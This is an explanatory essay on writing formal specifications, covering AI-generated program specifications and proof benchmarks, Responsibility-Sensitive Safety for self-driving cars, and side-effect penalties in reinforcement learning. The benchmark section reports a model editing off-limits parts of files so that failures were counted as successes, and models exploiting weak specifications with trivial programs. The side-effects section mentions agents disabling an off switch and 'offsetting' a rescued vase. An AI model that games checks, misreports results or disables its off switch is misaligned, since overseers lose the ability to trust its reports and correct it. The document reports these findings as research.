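Here |s| is the length of *s*, and positions count from zero. The list gets shorter by one, everything before position *k* stays where it is, and everything after it moves up one place. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that the formulas are grammatical and check a proof that some program satisfies them, but it can't compare the formulas with the English.

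Sorting shows how much can go wrong at this step. Suppose the request is "sort this list of numbers", and a model writes the postcondition:

r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever i < j < |r|

This requires the output to be in order. A correct sorting program satisfies it, and the proof goes through without a warning. So does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The formula says nothing about where the numbers come from. Adding conditions closes the gap more slowly than one might expect, as the list [3, 1, 3] shows:

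| Postcondition | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| … and contains the same values as the input | [1, 3] |
| … and has the same length | [1, 1, 3] |
| … and contains each value equally often | None |

Experts make this mistake too. One CLEVER task is to take the digits from 1 to 9 in a list, sort them, reverse the order and spell them out as words. Thakur and his co-authors wrote a reference specification for every task by hand, but the one for this task doesn't require each digit to appear as many times in the output as in the input, so a program that drops duplicates passes. Another task asks for the letters of each word to be sorted, and its reference specification doesn't require the new word to use the old word's letters.

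A third reference is about a function that should return `true` exactly when a list *q* reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most *w*:

result → palindrome(q)
result → sum(q) ≤ w
¬palindrome(q) → ¬result
¬(sum(q) ≤ w) → ¬result

The last two lines are the first two written backwards, so they add nothing. A program that always answers `false` satisfies all four. Thakur and colleagues used this specification in their paper to illustrate how to stop a model from copying its program out of the formula. Sosso and colleagues later listed it as flawed.

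### How researchers judge a generated specification

If somebody has already written a correct specification, one can compare the new formula with it. Ye and colleagues define two directions. Let P be the reference precondition, Q the reference postcondition and Q̂ the model's version. For every input x and output y:

Q̂ is sound if P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y)
Q̂ is complete if P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q̂(x, y)

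A postcondition is sound if it rejects every wrong output, and complete if it accepts every correct one. "The output is in order" is complete but badly unsound. Preconditions can also be wrong. If the model writes k < |s| − 1 in the example above, the specification doesn't constrain what the function does when asked to remove the last element.

A single specification can contain both kinds of mistake. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example, written by a language model for a function that swaps upper and lower case, that a verifier passed without errors. It requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would meet that requirement. The specification's precondition also excludes valid inputs such as "+".

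Ye and colleagues first try to prove soundness and completeness automatically. If that fails, they run test cases, and if the tests find no counterexample, they conclude only that the property "might hold". CLEVER is stricter because it requires the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference it hasn't seen.

Mutation testing, the deliberate damage that Fonseca and colleagues did to IronFleet, needs no reference formula, but it does need a working program. Here the tester looks for an input x on which the damaged version f′ differs from the original f. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses the pair (x, f′(x)) as a test that the specification should reject. If a mutant of a sorting program drops duplicates and the formula accepts its output, the formula is too weak. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) also asks a language model to invent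 defects that simple edits would miss, and keeps only mutants that fail the program's ordinary tests. In *SpecRL* (2026), a model proposes plausible wrong outputs directly, and the score is the share that the specification rejects. (These last two papers call this "completeness", although it corresponds to soundness in Ye's terms.)

In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), Feng and colleagues search for any output that the formula accepts other than the intended one. This works for the many programming exercises that have exactly one right answer. A robot can cross a room by countless acceptable routes, so finding a second one doesn't show that the formula is flawed. There is also no reference formula for harm to compare with, and no perfectly safe robot to introduce faults into.

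### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, proof was still the weakest step. Ye and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the 189 VERINA tasks. The best of these, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks, sound and complete specifications for 52.3 percent, and a successful proof for 4.9 percent. On CLEVER, the best systems completed one of 161 tasks from start to finish.

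Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave the models the specification and asked only for a program and a proof. They released 12,504 specifications and ran their main experiments on about 6,900 of them. At least one of nine models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean, three languages with proof checking. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program already exists and the model only has to get it verified, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in just over a year. (The second figure pools several models. The best single one reached 89 percent.)

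Bursuc and colleagues then read a random sample of the successes. Roughly 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. When the specifications were weak, the models often wrote trivial programs that satisfied them.

Sosso and colleagues reran CLEVER with newer systems based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Under the original rules, the best of them now completed 59 of the 161 tasks. The improvement isn't due to the model alone, because this system also had better tools and up to an hour per step, while the 2025 systems had ten minutes for the whole task. GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 72 of the 78 tasks that had sound references and no other defects. Half of Claude's proof attempts took less than seven minutes.

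Errors in the human-written specifications accounted for much of the gap between 59 and 161. The systems reported errors in 80 of the 161 references, and Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted every finding. Specialists had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing it. In 15 cases they had written "P and Q" where they meant "if P then Q", and in 12 they had left out brackets. One specification for a simple cipher had the shift backwards, so it required decryption instead of encryption.

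Attempts to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the flawed specifications and proved that the programs satisfied them. Comparing each reference with a second, independently written specification revealed most of the flawed ones. Feng and colleagues had earlier run automated tests on the same references and flagged 18.

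The AI systems' own specifications look much better. Claude produced at least one valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, at a typical cost of about 25 cents per attempt. A specification is valid if it is a defensible reading of the English. The AI systems mostly judged this themselves, though the researchers inspected Claude's arguments and found them reliable. Only 67 of Claude's specifications passed the equivalence test. That test is also flawed, because it treats any two specifications that no program can satisfy as equivalent, and Claude passed it that way twice.

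Some systems also bypassed the intended task. In early runs, Kimi often edited off-limits parts of the file, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, and some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a set-up in which one model writes eligibility rules as a formula and a second model writes a program to apply them. The second model can pass by having its program call the first model's formula. The proof then succeeds, but it provides no evidence that the two models independently understood the rules in the same way.

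### Translating an intention and finding one

These results make AI a credible translator. For short programs with a clear description, it may already write better specifications than a specialist in a hurry. People still need to check the specifications, but the checker doesn't always need to know formal logic. In one experiment in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made several attempts to specify a function that counts the distinct values in a sorted list. Some of its postconditions were wrong, but the verifier passed the program every time. A few tests with known answers exposed the mistakes, and someone who can't read the formula can still supply such tests.

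Translating English into a formal specification works only if the English determines what the specification should be. The CLEVER tasks are small exercises that programmers had used for years, yet the descriptions of 13 of them allowed more than one specification. One task is to extract the positive numbers from a list, but its description doesn't specify whether they must stay in order. Another is to find a root of a polynomial. The reference specification accepts an approximate root, but Claude kept requiring an exact one, which the task's number type often can't represent. When the researchers asked Claude to formalize up to four readings of each unresolved task, it produced 290 specifications for 105 tasks, and 15 of them matched the reference.

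A specification writer, human or AI, can't translate an intention the client hasn't formed. Suppose a shop wants its customers sorted by surname, and two of them are called Smith. The rule about counts permits either order. The shop may want the older account first, or, like Galois's clients, it may never have thought about it. A model can detect this ambiguity but can't resolve it from the request.

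Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the gap between what users intend and what programs do is now the bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. He reports that developers do significantly better on test problems when they work out the specification interactively with a tool. He lists two open problems: deciding what is worth asking the user, and automatically measuring whether the resulting specification is right.

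The 2026 results mostly support Galois's prediction that specification will be the bottleneck once proofs take little effort, at least for small programs. Nobody has shown the same for a system the size of seL4, where proofs may remain laborious for some time. For "never scald anyone", a model could write a formula within a minute or two and then list cases the formula leaves out, such as steam, for people to judge. That would help because people usually find it easier to judge a case than a formula. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is paying for tools to write and audit specifications.

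But the residents, the nurses and the insurer may give different answers, and an open-ended task always raises more questions. Developers could use the model to predict the remaining answers from what it has learnt about people, but its predictions would then be part of the trust base.

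## Rules for safe driving

Driving is also an open-ended task, but it looks easier to specify than a program whose client hasn't decided what it should do. Legislators and courts have spent a century deciding how drivers should behave, and most drivers agree on the main points.

The best-known attempt to write a checkable rule for safe driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a formal rule because test driving can't supply enough evidence. They put the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers at one per million hours, and assume the public will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Testing for one death per billion hours takes about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles.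 Even then, a car that averages one death per billion hours has about a 37 percent chance of finishing the test without one. The testing has to start again after any change to the planning software.

### Never the cause of a collision

No car can guarantee the obvious rule, `G ¬collision`. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors describe a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves into it, the car cannot avoid the crash, and it can stay out of that position only by staying parked. The tea robot had the same problem, because a person might lurch into the cup.

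RSS therefore requires that a car never be the *cause* of a collision. It takes this idea from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper turns the duty into five rules:

- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

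Two definitions make these rules precise enough to check. A situation is "dangerous" if two cars are too close both along the lane and across it, given their speeds. The "proper response" is what each car must then do, usually braking at a set minimum rate after a set reaction time. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A driver who gets too close to the car in front has to slow down, while two cars side by side have to stop drifting towards each other. A car is responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly.

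The proof that this works is by induction over time. A car sets off in a situation that isn't dangerous, and no collision can happen until the situation becomes dangerous. When it does, the gap is by definition still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The car keeps responding until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and then the argument repeats. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to junctions, pedestrians and hidden traffic, and conclude that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

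Some of the definitions are designed as much to make this proof work as to match the law. For example, RSS doesn't require a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, because the car would then have contradictory duties if a vehicle in front were braking. Without that requirement, a car can separately work out the limits that each nearby vehicle places on it and obey the strictest.

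Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not guarantee that a single car among human drivers will avoid collisions. Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) repeats Intel's description of a "Safe State" in which the car can't be the cause of an accident, whatever other vehicles do. This is true largely by definition. If the car in front brakes harder than the rules allow, the car behind can respond properly and still hit it, but under RSS the car in front is then responsible.

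Some collisions have no clear culprit. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car following it hits that vehicle. The follower kept a proper distance, and RSS allowed it to assume that the car ahead was doing the same. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aren't sure whether to blame it.

The difference between blame and harm is clearest with pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light. According to the paper, an approaching car can keep to its normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out while there is room to stop, the car must brake. If there isn't room, the car isn't responsible for hitting the pedestrian. A careful human who saw a child at the kerb would probably slow down anyway. "Never be to blame" is therefore not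 a conservative proxy for "never hurt anyone", because a car can satisfy it completely and still hit people.

### The following distance

The part of RSS that people quote most is its minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
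- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, in the worst case where it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because that car also moves forward before it stops.

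Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then:

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the rear car can promise to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to about 40.3 and the distance to about 36.3 metres. The other parameters matter just as much:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
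|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 81.5 m |

For comparison, the two-second rule gives 40 metres. The response time of 0.3 seconds isn't extreme, since Hasuo (2022) gives it as a sample value in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, with the same acceleration and braking rates as in the first calculation.

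If the front car's braking has no limit, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic couldn't flow normally. A higher limit, b_max, covers more of what real cars can do but makes the car behind keep a longer distance, so they want regulators to choose the values. The law requires "reasonable" care, and in RSS these values mostly determine what counts as reasonable. The proof holds for any values as long as b_min is smaller than b_max, so it provides no basis for choosing among them.

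The mathematics is fairly well developed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars in the same lane, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other, but leaves sideways movement to future work. Hasuo identifies two larger gaps. First, the five rules are informal, so nobody can strictly prove that a car that follows the formula also behaves responsibly. Second, engineers have to write and prove a separate rule for each driving scenario, and there are a huge number of them.

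### Ice, hills and better brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in a project funded by Intel and found collisions that it misses. If the rear car has the better brakes, so that b_min is 8 and b_max is 4, and everything else is as in the first calculation, the formula gives a minimum distance of 1.25 metres. But in the first second the front car travels 18 metres while the rear car, still accelerating, travels 21, so they collide before the rear car starts to brake. The formula misses this collision because it compares only the positions where the cars would come to rest, and the rear car would come to rest behind the front one.

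The safe gap in this case is 7.5 metres, and Koopman and his co-authors added a term that gives it. The original theorem is still true, because its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder. But someone who copies the formula into a program can easily leave out that assumption.

Their main criticism is that b_min isn't a fixed property of a car, because braking depends on the grip between tyre and road. On a slope, the tyres press less firmly on the road while gravity pulls the car downhill. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Puddles, worn treads and hot brakes reduce braking further. The rear car also can't determine what brakes or tyres the front car has. The two cars may even be on different surfaces of the same road. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the one behind, slightly to the side, is on ice.

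Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). It is about 40 metres if both cars have good grip, but 727 metres if the rear car may be on ice while the front car can brake at more than 1 g. Applying the worst case everywhere would give a conservative specification, but other drivers would hardly tolerate such large gaps on a warm summer day.

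Sometimes no following distance is enough to prevent a collision. The paper describes an icy valley in which the front car slides to the bottom and partway up the other side. The rear car, which had left a large gap, then slides down, and the front car slides backwards into it.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing up the "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a car is designed to operate. One small region might be a dry, flat highway at about 55 miles per hour, and another an icy hill. Engineers set bounds on braking within each region, prove what they can, and run physical tests. The car then has to estimate which region it is in, and that estimate remains uncertain.

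This separates what the proof covers from what it doesn't, but the difficult judgements remain outside the proof. A child might run out from behind any parked car, and the authors write that if self-driving cars always assumed this, there would be gridlock all day. They suggest that a car should instead become more cautious when, for example, a ball rolls into the street. That is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about probability that RSS does not prove.

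The industry responded by standardising the assumptions. Jack Weast, the Intel engineer among the three authors, chaired a working group at IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. The group produced IEEE 2846-2022, which defines, for each of a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions a safety model must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. The standard doesn't specify values for these assumptions. IEEE also published an accompanying review of the literature on how road users move (IEEE, 2022), and later guidance deals with finding suitable values. A manufacturer that follows the standard therefore has to consider a limit like b_max, but it still has to justify the number it chooses.

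### What the cameras report

RSS starts from a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and its proof assumes that the car's cameras and other sensors have produced that list correctly. If the sensors miss a stopped lorry, the software detects no dangerous situation and does not require the car to brake. The rule is then satisfied vacuously, as the tea robot's speed rule is in an empty corridor.

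Small errors can matter as much as failing to detect an object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A position error of 5 metres, less than 3.5 percent of the distance, can determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane or at the side of the road. The car must start braking firmly at once only if the vehicle appears to be in its lane.

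Developers can use redundant sensing systems to reduce the amount of test data they need. If two systems each miss an object once in 30,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both miss it about once in a billion. Developers can then test each system for the higher failure rate, which takes far less data. But the result depends heavily on the failures being independent, and heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

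Nobody has a formula for what the object detector should recognise, any more than for the tea robot's camera. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry answer in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* that engineers should start with the whole system. For a car, the requirement could be:

G (distance to the nearest object > d)

Engineers can then work backwards from this formula to the detection errors that would violate it. Missing a parked car across the street may be harmless, but missing a lorry in the lane for two seconds may not be. This gives the detector a more limited requirement that engineers can test, such as reporting any vehicle in the lane before it is within a certain distance.

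Seshia's approach largely solves the problem of what to write in the specification. Checking the specification still requires a world model, which now has to include how often the detector fails and in what weather.

The planning software is easier to deal with than the sensors. Hasuo describes a design in which an advanced controller, possibly too complicated to verify, drives the car as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple switch hands control to a second controller that makes the proper response. Only the switch and the second controller need a proof. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay that defends provable safety for AI, recommends a similar arrangement. However, the switch still relies on sensor data.

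The essay also shows how such a guarantee comes to need more assumptions. It originally stated that if other cars followed the rules, cars obeying RSS would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Later edits, marked in the text, add exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors. Each exception is reasonable, but there is no test for whether the list is complete.

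### When rules conflict

Driving rules sometimes conflict. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains that if an object suddenly appears in front of the car, the car must veer into the next lane to avoid it, as long as this doesn't cause another crash, even if it breaks lane-marking rules. A full set of traffic rules needs to specify many cases like this, where one rule takes priority over another.

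Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled them. In a rulebook, a rule doesn't simply pass or fail. It gives each possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation. A speed limit, for example, can score the time that the car spends above it. The designers then rank the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r on which x does worse, a higher-ranked rule r′ makes up for it:

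r(x) > r(y) ⇒ there is an r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

A simplified version of one of the paper's examples has a van blocking the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane marking and leave plenty of room. Three rules apply, and 1 means a violation:

| Action | Don't get stuck | Keep clear of obstacles | Stay in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0 |
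| Squeeze past | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the marking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the ranking, from the top, is "don't get stuck", "keep clear", "stay in the lane". Stopping is the worst option because it breaks the top rule. Squeezing past breaks the second rule and crossing the marking breaks only the third, so the car crosses the marking. If "stay in the lane" ranks above "keep clear", the car squeezes past instead. If the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules against each other, both ways of passing are acceptable and the manufacturer can choose.

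A ranking always produces a least bad option, whereas `G ¬collision` gives no guidance once a collision is unavoidable. A ranking also prevents any amount of convenience from outweighing a higher rule, which could happen with a reward function. The drawback is that a tiny improvement on a high-ranked rule outweighs everything below it. If "keep clear" rewarded every extra millimetre, the car would cross any number of lane markings to gain one. Censi and colleagues prevent this with a threshold beyond which more room makes no difference, but somebody has to choose that threshold too.

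In one of their experiments, the planner was driving a car at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because that gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, even though the impact was faster.

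Censi and colleagues write that this way of ranking collisions fully captures the idea behind RSS. A passenger and the company's lawyers would probably disagree about the ranking. Censi and colleagues think that engineers shouldn't settle such priorities, and that national or global regulation should set them after a public debate.

At the time, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, for a limited area of operation. The company estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. That number is manageable, but agreeing on the order of the rules would probably take much longer than writing them, because the paper leaves every priority below human safety open to discussion.

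### Traffic law in temporal logic

Other researchers start from the law itself. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated rules for German motorways. German law requires drivers to keep far enough back that they can normally stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. In simplified form, this becomes:

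G ((ahead ∧ same_lane ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → safe_gap)

Whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and hasn't just cut in, the gap must be safe. The exception is needed because a driver needs time to restore a safe gap after another vehicle cuts in. Defining the predicate `safe_gap` requires a formula like the one in RSS, with all its parameters.

The same section of German law forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. "Brake hard" can become a threshold in metres per second squared, but "compelling reason" is much harder to translate. A child in the road is a compelling reason, while a pigeon is a disputed case that can end up in court. A formula could accept hard braking whenever the vehicle ahead is also braking, but that would not cover braking for a child. It could instead list every compelling reason, but the list would have the same problem as the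 exceptions for lightning and meteors.

Words like "reasonable" let the law postpone such decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that standards of reasonable care change over time and that courts gradually clarify them through cases. Whoever writes a formula has to make these decisions in advance, and someone must revise the formula whenever the courts or the public change their minds.

Simple rules can be wrong if taken literally. A rule that a car may go on green would allow it to hit another car stuck in the junction. Under RSS, a green light therefore gives a car priority over other routes, but the car must still brake for a vehicle in its way if it has room.

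Temporal logic describes what happens, so it also cannot express what a driver is allowed to do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS forbids aggressive driving and permits assertive driving without stating these rules in a logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. The paper rewrites the rules in deontic logic, which has separate symbols for obligation and permission. One can then check whether the duties are consistent, but somebody still has to define the boundary between assertive and aggressive driving.

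### Regulators and manufacturers

Intel and Mobileye promoted RSS to regulators early on. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, describe it as a "technology-neutral performance benchmark for regulators". Mobileye was using it in its self-driving test cars by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapted it to driver-assistance systems, so that a car with a human driver could brake automatically before the gap became unsafe. A free software library provides RSS rules for driving simulators.

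Regulators have borrowed the approach more readily than the whole model. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It forbids such a system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which is close to RSS in both its strengths and its vagueness. For one situation, where a slower vehicle cuts in, the regulation also gives a formula. Provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision if:

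time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the difference in speed, and the time to collision is the gap divided by that difference. The numbers correspond to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the cars' speeds differ by 10 m/s, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than about 1.2 seconds, which is a gap of about 12 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to make this kind of decision, although this one covers only one manoeuvre.

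Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Because this standard is written in ordinary language, people can apply it to situations engineers didn't anticipate, but a formal verifier can't check whether a car meets it.

Work on the assumptions has continued at IEEE. Weast stepped down as chair in 2022, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo, the robotaxi company, took over temporarily, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary, so this was no longer mainly Intel's project. IEEE's *Working Group Materials* include a paper on how several formal safety models, not all from one company, use the standard's assumptions. In April 2025 the group published IEEE 3321, which recommends ways to decide which assumptions apply in a given scene, update them as the scene changes, and find suitable values.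 IEEE's *WG* page warns that complying with these recommendations "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment to the original standard, 2846a, came out as an approved draft in May 2026 and adds scenarios and types of road user. The group also planned a workshop for July 2026 to consider new projects.

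## Unwanted side effects

Most driving rules concern a few outcomes, especially collisions, but a household robot can do damage in far more ways, such as scratching a table, deleting a photo or leaving a door open. AI researchers call such damage a side effect, meaning an unwanted change to the surroundings that the task didn't require. They have tried listing what a system must leave alone. To avoid having to write such a list, they have also tried measuring how much the system changes its surroundings overall.

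### A list of things to leave alone

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbidding robots to injure people, but its own examples are more ordinary. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to get disk use below 90 percent, deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

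They proposed two constraints for planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The stricter one is `dont-disturb(C)`. If W₀ is the world at the start and Wⱼ is the world after action j, it requires, for every instance of C:

C true in W₀ ⇒ C true in Wⱼ, for every j

In the notation used for the tea robot, this is `C → G C`, a safety property in the strict sense. It doesn't require the agent to fix anything that was already wrong. If all of someone's files should be private but one is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies all of these constraints, so they can never contradict each other.

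The weaker constraint, `restore(C)`, applies only at the end of the plan. An agent may uncompress a file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. A `dont-disturb` constraint overrides the user's orders, and the user's orders override `restore`.

To enforce `dont-disturb`, the planner checks every effect of an action against every constraint before it adds the action to the plan. Suppose the constraint is:

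`dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

In other words, every file must either be on a backup tape or still exist. If the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`, which isn't on tape, the check finds a conflict. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, there is no problem. Here the file did exist, so this doesn't apply.
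- **Confront.** If the action has the bad effect only under some condition, make that condition false. Deletion has no such condition.
- **Evade.** Make another part of the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse.** Leave the action out and look for another plan.

The agent therefore backs up the file or frees the space in some other way. If it can't do either, it disobeys the order.

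This is a formal specification, and the check is fast. But the method assumes that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that nothing else changes it, and that every action has predictable effects. A person also has to write each constraint. The backup rule doesn't cover oil on a highway. A rule about oil would take one line, but somebody has to think of it first, as with the missing rule in the Wi-Fi handshake.

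Completing a task can also require some damage. "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs," Weld and Etzioni write, and they ask how many. They considered requiring the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but the planner might then have to examine every possible plan to find the one that uses the least.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) replaces the separate constraints with a penalty for each fact that the plan leaves different from the initial state. This requires no list of forbidden changes, but if every penalty is equal, leaving a chair in a new place counts as much as breaking it.

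### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

A robot can move a chair back, but it may not be able to mend one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a measure on this difference. They were working with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

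reward − β·d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much deviations matter.

For d, they first define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. (Another version discounts states that take longer to reach.) Relative reachability is then the average loss over all the states in the set S:

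d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Take a room where the robot can stand at the door or the window, and a vase is either intact or broken. That gives four states. The robot can break the vase but can't mend it, and the baseline is the room with the vase intact:

| State x | Reachable from baseline | Reachable after the vase breaks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
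| At the window, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At the door, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the window, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Walking from the door to the window incurs no penalty, because the robot can walk back. The designer does not have to write a separate rule about vases.

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

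Relative reachability improves on this less than it might seem to. If the room has several vases, each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25, and the tenth about 0.001, so the penalty gives a robot that has already broken nine vases very little reason to spare the tenth.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

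Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the agent can expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all goals, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward.

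Suppose the two auxiliary goals are displaying flowers and keeping the table clear, and the robot could still score 10 on each after doing nothing. Knocking the vase off the table reduces the flower score to 0 and raises the table score to 14. The penalty is 10 + 4 = 14, and dividing by 20 gives 0.7. With Turner and colleagues' default of λ = 0.67, the robot loses about 0.47 points for the action.

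The gain of 4 counts too, because an agent can gain options in ways people don't want, for instance by disabling its off switch.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. A broken machine, for example, is bad for almost anyone who wants to make something with it, so protecting random goals will often protect the one the designer forgot to mention. In one small test world, five random goals were enough.

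### Compared with what?

Both penalties need a baseline, for the same reason that definitions of harm need a default action. ARIA's safety programme also uses a comparison with doing nothing. Researchers have mainly tried three baselines, and each can make an agent behave badly.

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but the world also changes without the agent, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to block other people's changes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, although its own task has nothing to do with sushi.

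The inaction baseline compares the current world with the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

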